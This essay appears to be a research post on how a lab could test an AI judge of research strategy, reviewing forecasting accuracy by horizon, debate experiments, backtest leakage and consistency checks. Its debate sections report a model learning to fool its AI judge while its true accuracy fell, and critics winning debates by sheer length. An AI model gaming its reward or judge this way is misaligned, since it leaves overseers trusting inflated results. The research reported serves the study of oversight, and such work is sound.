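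About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5, which is the chance level. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate then as they were 125 days before closing. Just before closing, almost everyone was right. Muehlhauser thinks these results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, though the project had no questions long enough to test this.

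Ordinary forecasters' accuracy fell to chance when they forecast only a year ahead, a much shorter range than in the popular version of Tetlock's claim. The experts in his earlier project did better than chance several years ahead, but they answered different questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. Only the longest-running questions given to the ordinary forecasters could have forecasts from 375 days before closing, and those questions may have been unusually difficult.

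People who forecast equally well shortly before an outcome may differ greatly in accuracy a year earlier. The lab should therefore record the judge's verdict when it makes the decision and score that verdict, even if the judge later revises it. If the lab scores a verdict given after early experiments have made the answer fairly obvious, a poor judge could look nearly as good as an excellent one.

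### Why long forecasts can look as accurate as short ones

Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants show no clear relation between accuracy and time horizon. Prieto reports an average Brier score of .217 for all 743 graded predictions. About half of these came true, so giving every prediction a 50% chance would have scored about .25, which is worse. The discrimination score was .037, about 15% of the highest possible when half of all events happen. That is close to the share of variation that Tetlock's experts predicted, although the two groups answered very different questions.

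Prieto attributes the flat pattern to staff choosing what to predict. They may avoid long-range questions that look too uncertain and pick ones with a fairly predictable answer. A grantmaker might be willing to predict whether a well-funded institute will still exist in five years, but not what it will discover. Staff have less need to filter short-range questions because most of the relevant information is already available.

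Also, only 13% of the predictions had a horizon of four years or more. The records covered about six years, so a four-year prediction could have come due only if staff made it in the first two years or so. A modest decline in accuracy would be hard to see in so few results.

The pattern varies on other forecasting platforms. Prieto notes that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens in the Good Judgment Project and, less clearly, on Metaculus. On PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions of their own choosing, longer-range predictions tend to be more accurate. This may be because people save their long-range predictions for things they feel sure about.

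A lab could wrongly conclude that its judge's skill doesn't fade over longer horizons if it only asks about distant outcomes that are easy to predict. For example, the judge might be right on 70% of both the decisions that resolve quickly and those that resolve slowly, but only because the slow ones were easier. Tetlock largely avoided this problem in 1988 and 1997 by asking about every country at all three horizons. The lab could similarly ask its judge where each project will stand after six months, one year and three years.

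### Technology, the economy and the far future

Fye and colleagues (2013) reviewed technology forecasts and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than any of the studies above. Tarsney quotes their finding that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". This is hard to interpret because a random guess about a date depends on the range of dates the guesser chooses from. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the review's model of random guessing.

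A follow-up that Muehlhauser had commissioned from the same research group shows how such a comparison can go wrong. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990, which was close to the true figure of 58.5%. The researchers marked it wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, which was too early by their rules. They also marked wrong a 1975 forecast of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, because the stations already had them in 1972. A forecaster who is well informed about the future could still do worse than chance on a test like this.

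Economists have much better data. The Unassuming Economist (2018) quotes an analysis by *The Economist* of 100,000 forecasts of economic growth in 15 rich countries over 20 years. The forecasts were fairly accurate over short periods and much less accurate over longer ones. The largest errors came before recessions. For years in which the economy shrank, forecasts made 22 months before the end of the year were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

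But economic forecasts can be well calibrated much further ahead. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. For variables that tend to return to an average, one of the best models predicts that each year's value will be partway between the previous year's value and that average. For variables that drift, such a model starts from the latest value and allows for larger changes in more distant years. These models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years. Lunsford and West report in the conclusion of their working paper (quoted by the blog himaginary, 2026) that good calibration was not possible at 50 years.

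These results are compatible because a model can be well calibrated just by giving a wide range. If its 90% range for growth is −2% to 6%, and growth falls in that range nine times out of ten, the model is calibrated but can't predict when the next recession will come.

Some philosophers and economists are interested in much longer horizons. Longtermists believe we should choose our actions mainly for their effects on the very distant future, so it matters to them whether anyone can predict those effects. Bernard and Vivalt address this question in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which the forum post *When decay meets stakes* discusses. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy.

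Bernard has also estimated how quickly uncertainty grows, using forecasts of the long-run results of randomised trials. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* describes the model behind this work. It treats each forecast of a project's benefits as a true value plus noise, and the noise increases with the horizon. The noisier the forecast, the more one should discount it:

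best estimate = forecast × spread of true values / (spread of true values + noise)

Both the spread and the noise are variances, and the formula assumes that a typical project has no effect. Suppose the lab's judge predicts a benefit of 10 from the interpretability tools within a year and 30 from the training method in ten years. If the noise is a quarter of the spread for the tools and four times the spread for the training method, the best estimates are 8 and 6. The lab should choose the tools, even though the predicted benefit of the training method was three times as large. It should make the opposite choice if the noise grows slowly enough with the length of the forecast, so it needs to know how quickly its judge's accuracy declines for longer forecasts as well as how accurate the judge is on short ones.

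### How forecasts about AI have fared

The lab's decisions depend on the pace of AI progress. Interpretability tools designed for current models may be useless if much more capable models arrive before the tools are ready. The evidence from forecasts about nuclear weapons and recessions is therefore less relevant than the track record of AI forecasters.

Some one-year forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI graded, the median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 40% of the extremely hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate about a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%, and they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they also expected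 about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity provides evidence on forecasts made about three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that occurred. Three were benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

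| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge benchmark (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading benchmark (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On these four results, someone who always said 50% would have had a much better Brier score than either group. But this comparison includes only surprises in one direction. All four happened mainly because language models improved faster than people expected, so each group made something closer to one large error than four independent ones.

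The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the tournament's questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving trends, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat continuing the trend.

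More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own projections from March 2025, which extended existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too low.

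Some of the groups that Todd scored did much better than others, so part of the error in AI forecasts may come from the forecasters and their methods, not the horizon. The scores therefore don't establish that such forecasts are good for one year and useless after three. The success of company leaders is also hard to interpret. They may understand the technology better, or they may be habitual optimists who happened to live through very fast progress. As with the nuclear experts, one run of history isn't enough to fully separate skill from a lucky outlook.

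An AI judge may avoid some of these errors. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on conventional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this ability declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions about what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Every research-strategy decision includes at least two conditional questions, one for each direction the lab could take.

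### What a shrinking edge does to the sample size

Nobody has measured how quickly a judge of research strategy loses its edge. For illustration, suppose that a judge has a true accuracy of 70% on decisions that resolve at once, and that its edge of 20 percentage points halves with every two years of horizon:

edge after h years = 20 × (1/2)^(h/2)

The judge would then be right 60% of the time at two years and 55% at four. Each halving of the edge over chance roughly quadruples the number of decisions the lab needs.

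A slower decline is also plausible. The experts' discrimination in Expert Political Judgment fell from .027 for forecasts about one and a half years ahead to .021 for forecasts about four years ahead. Discrimination depends on the square of the gap between forecasts that turn out well and badly, so an edge would have fallen by only about 12%. At that rate, it would halve roughly every 14 years. The table gives the number of resolved decisions the lab would need under each assumption, with the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% power as before.

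| Time to resolve | Edge halves every 2 years | Edge halves every 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 37 | 37 |
| 2 years | 153 | 45 |
| 4 years | 616 | 56 |
| 6 years | about 2,470 | 68 |

If accuracy declines slowly as the horizon lengthens, long horizons are a problem mainly because the lab has to wait. If it declines quickly, even a lab willing to wait couldn't realistically collect enough slow decisions, because it would need 616, which would take more than 60 years at ten usable decisions a year. In the few studies of accuracy by horizon, each rate is compatible with the results for some group of forecasters on some subject.

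Combining quick and slow decisions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third of the lab's decisions resolve at once, a third after two years and a third after four, and the edge halves every two years. The judge's average edge is then about 11.7 points, and the lab needs about 112 decisions to detect it. About 37 of these are quick decisions, which would have been enough on their own. The other 75 add enough noise to cancel out the information they provide.

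The lab could count the slow decisions with less weight, but to choose the weights it would have to know how quickly the judge's edge declines. It could also test the judge only on quick decisions. A judge that passed would have shown skill over weeks or months, but could still be close to guessing on the decisions that commit a team for years.

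## Can quick questions or past decisions stand in for slow ones?

Quick questions and past decisions could give the lab hundreds of outcomes within months. But they are good evidence about slow decisions only if skill at them carries over to slow ones, and the lab would need the outcomes of many slow decisions to check that. Another problem with past decisions is that an AI judge may have already read how they turned out.

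### Debates with an answer key

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes sandwiching, the usual way to test debate, in which experimenters check whether debate can help non-experts do as well as experts. This test requires experts whose answers are reliable, and research strategy may not have such experts.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters argue over a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The final phase collected 953 judgments, but on only 47 questions, so they contain less information than judgments on 953 separate questions would. The verified quotes matter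 a lot because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story. The lab's debaters would lack this safeguard, since they would have no results to quote.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. With 128 questions, a score near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit on any one of the other tasks.

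Later experiments used more contentious or less familiar questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy was highest when several people read a debate and voted, with confident votes given more weight. It rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence, which they did in about a quarter of cases. A lab might want to act only on confident verdicts, but it would have to assume that confidence predicts accuracy equally well on slow decisions.

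Results for one judge don't always hold for another, even on the same questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with consultancy on 976 programming problems, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Debate improved one AI judge's score by up to 14 points and made no clear difference to two others. It seemed to help when the debater criticising a solution was better than the judge at spotting errors, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The lab would need an answer key to check whether its own critic was better than its judge at spotting errors.

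An answer key can also reveal when training has gone wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. They had the answers but used them only to measure accuracy. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, it learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When an opponent criticised the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training directly on the answers reached 77.3%. Without the answers, the experimenters could have mistaken the rising reward for progress, and a lab that trained debaters on research strategy could easily make the same mistake.

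### Predicting which method works better

In all of these experiments the answer already existed. Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to the lab's problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. For their system, they trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for earlier papers.

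Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took their pairs from leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and trained a much smaller model. The table gives the results of both studies. The 95% margins of error are calculated as if every pair were independent, but the same idea can appear in several pairs, so the true margins are wider.

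| Test | Pairs | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 1,585 | 77.0% (±2) | GPT-4.1 without the training, 51.4% |
| Conference papers, language topics | 45 | 64.4% (±14) | Majority of five experts, 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% (±16) | None |
| Language leaderboards | 869 | 77.1% (±3) | GPT-5, 61.1% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 705 | 45.7% (±4) | GPT-5, 46.0% |

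The chance score is unclear here because each model judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, while one that chose at random the first time and repeated its choice would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe models without the special training as no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. A model that scores 51% but changes its answer with the order on a quarter of the pairs has picked the better idea in about two thirds of the rest.

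The system's lead over the experts could be luck. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, and the experts' majority verdict was right on 22. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs. A system only as good as the experts would be right on at least 15 of those 23 about one time in ten. The result on unpublished ideas could also be luck, since someone guessing would get at least 21 of 33 right about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each of those ideas, so a much larger test of this kind would take a great deal of researchers' time.

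Mule and colleagues found that a judge's lead can disappear when the subject changes. Their model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks, but the two were level in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Both tests used quick questions about benchmark scores, so they are much more like each other than like a decision about research strategy. All but one of the trained models they checked for bias also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Favouring newer ideas can work on old leaderboards, where recent ideas are often stronger, but it doesn't help a lab choose between two new ideas.

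Even a perfect score on these tests would leave most of the lab's decision untested, because no benchmark compares interpretability tools with a training method for honesty.

### Questions that AI writes and grades

AI can also produce large numbers of quick questions about the future. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system whose AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, propose questions, discard the unclear ones and later look up the answers. In six days it wrote 1,499 questions due to resolve by the end of 2025, about three months later. A forecaster carefully checked 100 of them and found two wrong answers and two questions the system should have cancelled because nobody could properly answer them.

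That is almost ten times as many outcomes as the lab needs to detect a judge with a true accuracy of 60%, and it is enough to separate good AI forecasters from mediocre ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.123 to 0.146, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. A forecaster that always gave the base rate would have scored about 0.207.

But the questions are mostly about things like drug approvals, court cases and hurricanes. None of the twelve topic groups is about research, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that questions based on news favour current affairs over science and technology. They also noticed that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it, so a judge could get many questions right just by knowing this. Bosse and colleagues suggest extending the system to conditional questions about what would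 happen if someone took a particular action, which are the kind the lab needs.

Other sets of forecasting questions are also lopsided. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, report that about half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions were about security and defence, and only 4% about science and technology. They see little evidence that skill on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

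The lab could have a similar system write questions about its own projects, such as whether the interpretability tools will find a planted fault by March. Those questions would be more relevant, but most would be about milestones, and meeting a milestone doesn't guarantee that a project will succeed. GiveWell's chlorine dispenser project met its installation milestone but later disappointed.

### How many judges would show that skill carries over?

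To rely on quick questions, the lab has to know whether judges who do well on them also do well on slow decisions. It could measure the correlation between the two across many judges. The number of judges it needs to detect a correlation of r is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))]² + 3

The lab needs 85 judges with records on both kinds of question to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. It needs 29 to detect a correlation of 0.5.

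A correlation as low as 0.3 would not be surprising. Forecasters' ranks by Brier score correlated at only about 0.4 from one season of the Good Judgment Project to the next, even though the questions in both seasons were fairly short-term.

Even 85 judges are too few if each has few resolved slow decisions. Suppose each judge has ten, and judges' true accuracies on slow decisions average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Luck accounts for about 70% of the variation in their slow records. Even if the lab measured quick skill perfectly, a true correlation of 0.3 between quick and slow skill would be measured as 0.17, and the lab would need about 286 judges to detect it.

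The lab could, at little expense, ask 286 AI judges to rule on the same ten slow decisions, but the correlation between their results on quick questions and slow ones would then depend on just ten outcomes. If most of those outcomes depended on whether models still reason in readable text, the lab would mostly learn whether the judges who did well on quick questions had also guessed right about that. Many of the judges would probably also be versions of the same few models. To establish the link, the lab would still need a good number of slow outcomes, and it was using quick questions to avoid needing them.

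A correlation also doesn't show whether judges are any good on average. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and judges' accuracies on slow decisions average 50%, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge two standard deviations above average on quick questions, roughly the top 2%, would be right on only about 56% of slow decisions. The lab would need more than 400 slow decisions to confirm that directly.

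The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity may eventually provide better evidence because it asked forecasters about both near and distant years, but most of its questions have not resolved yet. Tetlock's nuclear forecasts already cover both 5 and 25 years. However, a study with 47 forecasters could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or higher, and only three countries changed status.

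The lab could still use quick questions to reject some judges. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics learned to win almost every debate by writing more, until the experimenters limited them to 150 words. If a judge is swayed by length, a lab should not trust it with any kind of decision. A poor score at predicting results is harder to interpret. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues were right on about half of the pairs, but few people would conclude from this that experienced researchers know nothing about research strategy.

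### Asking about the past

In a backtest, the lab uses past decisions whose outcomes it knows but the judge doesn't. It might describe two research directions as they looked in 2022, hold a debate, and compare the verdict with what had happened by 2025. The lab could collect hundreds of cases from published research. In some of them, other people will have pursued both directions, so the lab could also see how the rejected option turned out.

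If a decision resolved after an AI judge's training cutoff, the judge's training data can't include the outcome, but it may include early results. To rule that out, the lab needs a judge whose cutoff came before the decision was made. If the decision took eighteen months to resolve, that cutoff will be at least eighteen months old when the outcome is known. The lab will probably have replaced the judge by then, so the backtests least likely to be contaminated by early results would be of judges it no longer uses.

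If the lab tests a newer judge, it has to stop the judge from using what it knows about later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't work reliably. The debaters must not know the outcome either. A debater who knew that the interpretability tools had worked could make a much more specific case for them, and the judge would seem skilled just for believing that case.

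Paleka and colleagues describe several less obvious leaks. Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. One test set included only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and one of them was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer had to be yes, because a no could not have been confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this problem, as did at least 10% in another. Research decisions can have the same problem, because a project can succeed early but may take years to fail for certain.

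Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a judge searches for old papers, the search engine may similarly favour the ones that later became important.

Stated training cutoffs are not fully reliable either. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was later, and it gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting, though it might have guessed the date from earlier news. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolve after the model's release. They showed that it would be hard to rule out that leaks had inflated published results, but they did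 not prove that this had happened.

The system built by Wen and colleagues scored 77% on published ideas and 63.6% on 33 pairs of unpublished ones. Some published results might have leaked, even though every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's stated cutoff. The unpublished ideas might also have been harder to judge, or the drop could be chance, because the margin of error for 33 pairs includes 77%.

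### Can the lab measure a leak?

Researchers usually look for leaks by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can suggest a leak where there is none. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have learned the answers in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because their knowledge grew more outdated over time. A real leak can produce the same pattern, and Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone, however many there are, aren't enough to tell a leak from outdated knowledge.

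Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly improve a judge's score. Suppose a judge with no memory of the outcome would give a project a 40% chance of success, and the project succeeds. The Brier score is 0.36. If a vague memory of the success moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the judge says 70% and the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters less error.

The same problem affects judges that only pick sides. A judge that remembers a tenth of the outcomes and guesses the rest will be right 55% of the time. It would pass the lab's 616-decision test for a 55% judge about 80% of the time, and adding more old decisions would make it more likely to pass.

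Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure a leak. The first assumes that accuracy without a leak should change gradually over time, so a sudden rise in errors right at the cutoff suggests that the model had read some of the earlier outcomes. The second compares the model with one that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Both methods worked on models in which they had deliberately planted leaks. Among leading models, they found one sign of a leak at a cutoff. They found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

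So the lab doesn't have to dismiss every backtest. But both methods need many questions from before and after the cutoff, and a few hundred research decisions spread over ten years would leave only a handful near any one date.

### Models that have only read old text

Another solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also describes several others. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. One of the largest, Talkie, was trained on English text published before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because they can insert present-day facts into old documents.

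There is some evidence that these cutoffs work. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how probable models rated descriptions of historical events. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model assigned similar probabilities to events from any period.

But these models are small by current standards. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and most of the others have far fewer. They are probably too weak to follow a debate about research strategy. Even if one of them judged well, the lab would not know how good its own judge was.

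Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which the Free Press Journal described in October 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test would provide only one outcome, and Hassabis picked it knowing that the theory succeeded. A judge of research strategy that favoured every bold theory in 1911 would have backed relativity along with many ideas that failed, so the lab would need to test its judge on the failures too.

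### How much is a large backtest worth?

Failures are hard to find in old records. Researchers publish more of their successes, and a direction they abandoned after three months may leave no trace. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with companies. When a company shuts down, journalists stop writing about it, so a test built from later news will contain few questions about how badly the company did.

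The lab could instead measure how influential each direction became. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) is part of early work on whether AI can anticipate where research is heading. But a direction can attract many papers because it is fashionable or because a large company paid for it, so a judge could be excellent at predicting what other researchers will work on without knowing what they should work on.

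The outcomes of old decisions may also share causes. Over the past decade, methods that made good use of more computing power have often won in AI research, so a judge could get many decisions right by always favouring them. Suppose the lab collects 616 decisions from that decade, and the correlation between the judge's results on any two of them is 0.1. The effective sample size is then 616/(1 + 0.1 × 615), or about 10. Paleka and colleagues recommend running backtests over several separate periods, so that no single development decides the result. Modern AI research has not existed long enough to provide many such periods.

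Research conditions have also changed. When people ran most experiments by hand, it made sense to abandon a direction after a few expensive failures. If AI systems can try a new version every half hour, a lab should probably keep going for longer. A judge that did well on decisions from 2018 might now give up on good ideas too soon.

A large backtest is still useful for rejecting judges. Suppose a judge can't beat a simple rule, such as always backing the method that uses more computing power, on hundreds of old decisions. Leaked outcomes usually help a judge, so this one has probably failed despite having an advantage. The lab should look for another judge unless it has good reason to think conditions have changed in this one's favour. If a judge does beat the rule, the lab still has to work out how much of the score came from skill, how much from leaked outcomes, and how much from a trend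 that may have ended.

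## Can a judge be scored before the outcomes are known?

A lab can score a judge on the day it answers by comparing its answers with those of skilled forecasters, checking whether its answers are consistent with each other, or testing it for abilities that good forecasters tend to have. Among people, such scores predict accuracy fairly well on questions that resolve within a few months. They are better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones, and nobody seems to have tried them on research-strategy decisions.

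### Distance from a strong group

Proxy scoring compares a judge's forecast with a group's forecast instead of the outcome. Suppose a group of strong forecasters gives the interpretability tools a 70% chance of success. A judge who says 65% gets a proxy score of 0.0025 (0.05 squared), and a judge who says 40% gets 0.09. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

The two scores are closely related. For a project with a given true probability of success,

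average Brier score = (forecast − true probability)² + true probability × (1 − true probability)

If the true probability is 70%, the last term is 0.21, which is the best average score anyone can get. The judge who says 65% averages 0.2125 and the judge who says 40% averages 0.30. So if the group is right, the proxy score is exactly the part of the Brier score that the judge could have avoided. Because it leaves out the luck of the outcome, a lab with a good enough group could compare judges on fewer questions.

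Atanasov and Himmelstein tested proxy scores on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.60 between proxy scores on one half and accuracy on the other. The correlation for past accuracy was 0.74, so proxy scores had most of the predictive power of past accuracy without using any outcomes. They also describe a study by Witkowski and colleagues that compared forecasters in pairs. After 30 questions, the person with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

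In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho report a correlation of 0.66 between proxy scores and accuracy on the same questions, among 175 people who forecast events such as the 2020 US presidential election. Proxy scores on one set of five or six questions had a correlation of about 0.43 with accuracy on another set. Even so, the person with the best proxy score was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, mainly because that person made few large errors. The scores were less useful for telling good forecasters from excellent ones.

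Atanasov and Himmelstein expect measures like this to be the most valuable ones in tournaments with very long-range questions, where accuracy data arrive too late. That is plausible, but the Good Judgment Project's questions typically stayed open for less than three months.

The lab's bigger problem is finding a group that is good at research strategy. Experts who predicted which of two research ideas had worked better were right only about half the time. If the lab had scored its judge by how closely it matched those experts, it would mostly have measured conformity rather than good judgment.

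### Predicting what another group will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related method, which divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to research a question carefully, your best guess about that group's forecast is usually your best guess about the truth.

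This method only works if forecasters expect each other to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could each build a careful model and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. If everyone knows that one of them will do the careful work anyway, the other two have to do it too in order to win. The method therefore needs forecasters with a reputation for taking questions seriously.

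In their first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as the price of oil, less than four weeks ahead. They offered some of them a bonus for accuracy and others a bonus for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than people whose bonus depended on a lottery. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the people who tried to match the panel did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as accuracy bonuses do. But the experiment didn't test whether someone with a good reciprocal score is likely to be accurate on other questions, which the lab would need to know before using the score to choose a judge.

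The second experiment was closer to a research-strategy decision. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could ever observe most of those outcomes, just as the lab will never see how its rejected training method would have turned out. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

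Yet the forecasters were too optimistic about the pandemic itself. Their median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the true number was about 379,000. This was near their 75th percentile, so they had considered it possible. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Other rankings held up better, including their low ranking of a ban on large gatherings. Both teams drew on published models and news reports, so they may have agreed partly because they read the same things.

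Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. A forecaster who notices something important scores better by ignoring it if the other group has probably missed it. In a survey after the COVID-19 experiment, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. With five people, it is 59%. Few labs could find 50 people who know a new research area well.

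*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for ranking ways to reduce risk. The lab could also use reciprocal scoring to compare two research directions, but the scores would measure only how well its judge predicts expert opinion. The lab would still need a reason to trust the experts.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Consistency checks work on a single judge. Suppose a judge gives a direction a 30% chance of success, but a 40% chance to "succeeds and is published by 2028". The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the direction to succeed. The lab knows immediately that at least one forecast is off by 5 percentage points or more.

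Other checks use the rules for combining probabilities. The chances of success and failure should add up to 100%. If the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab will fund a project and a 40% chance that the project will succeed if funded, it should give a 20% chance that both will happen.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for AI systems whose answers people can't verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they report that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. They also report that an AI system for bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

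In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended this work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured a forecaster's inconsistency as the amount a trader could earn by betting against it. In the example above, the trader could buy a $1 bet on success from the judge for 30 cents, and sell the judge a $1 bet on "succeeds and is published by 2028" for 40 cents. The trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens, and earns another dollar if the direction succeeds but nobody publishes it in time.

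Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Training on forecasting questions can also improve both consistency and accuracy, as it did for one model with eight billion parameters. The team also released consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so it is too early to say whether consistency tracks accuracy over several years.

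The evidence for people is similar. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.50 between accuracy and scores on an 18-question test of coherent forecasting, and 0.39 for a nine-question version. Tetlock's nuclear experts were more accurate than non-experts and also better at compounding probabilities.

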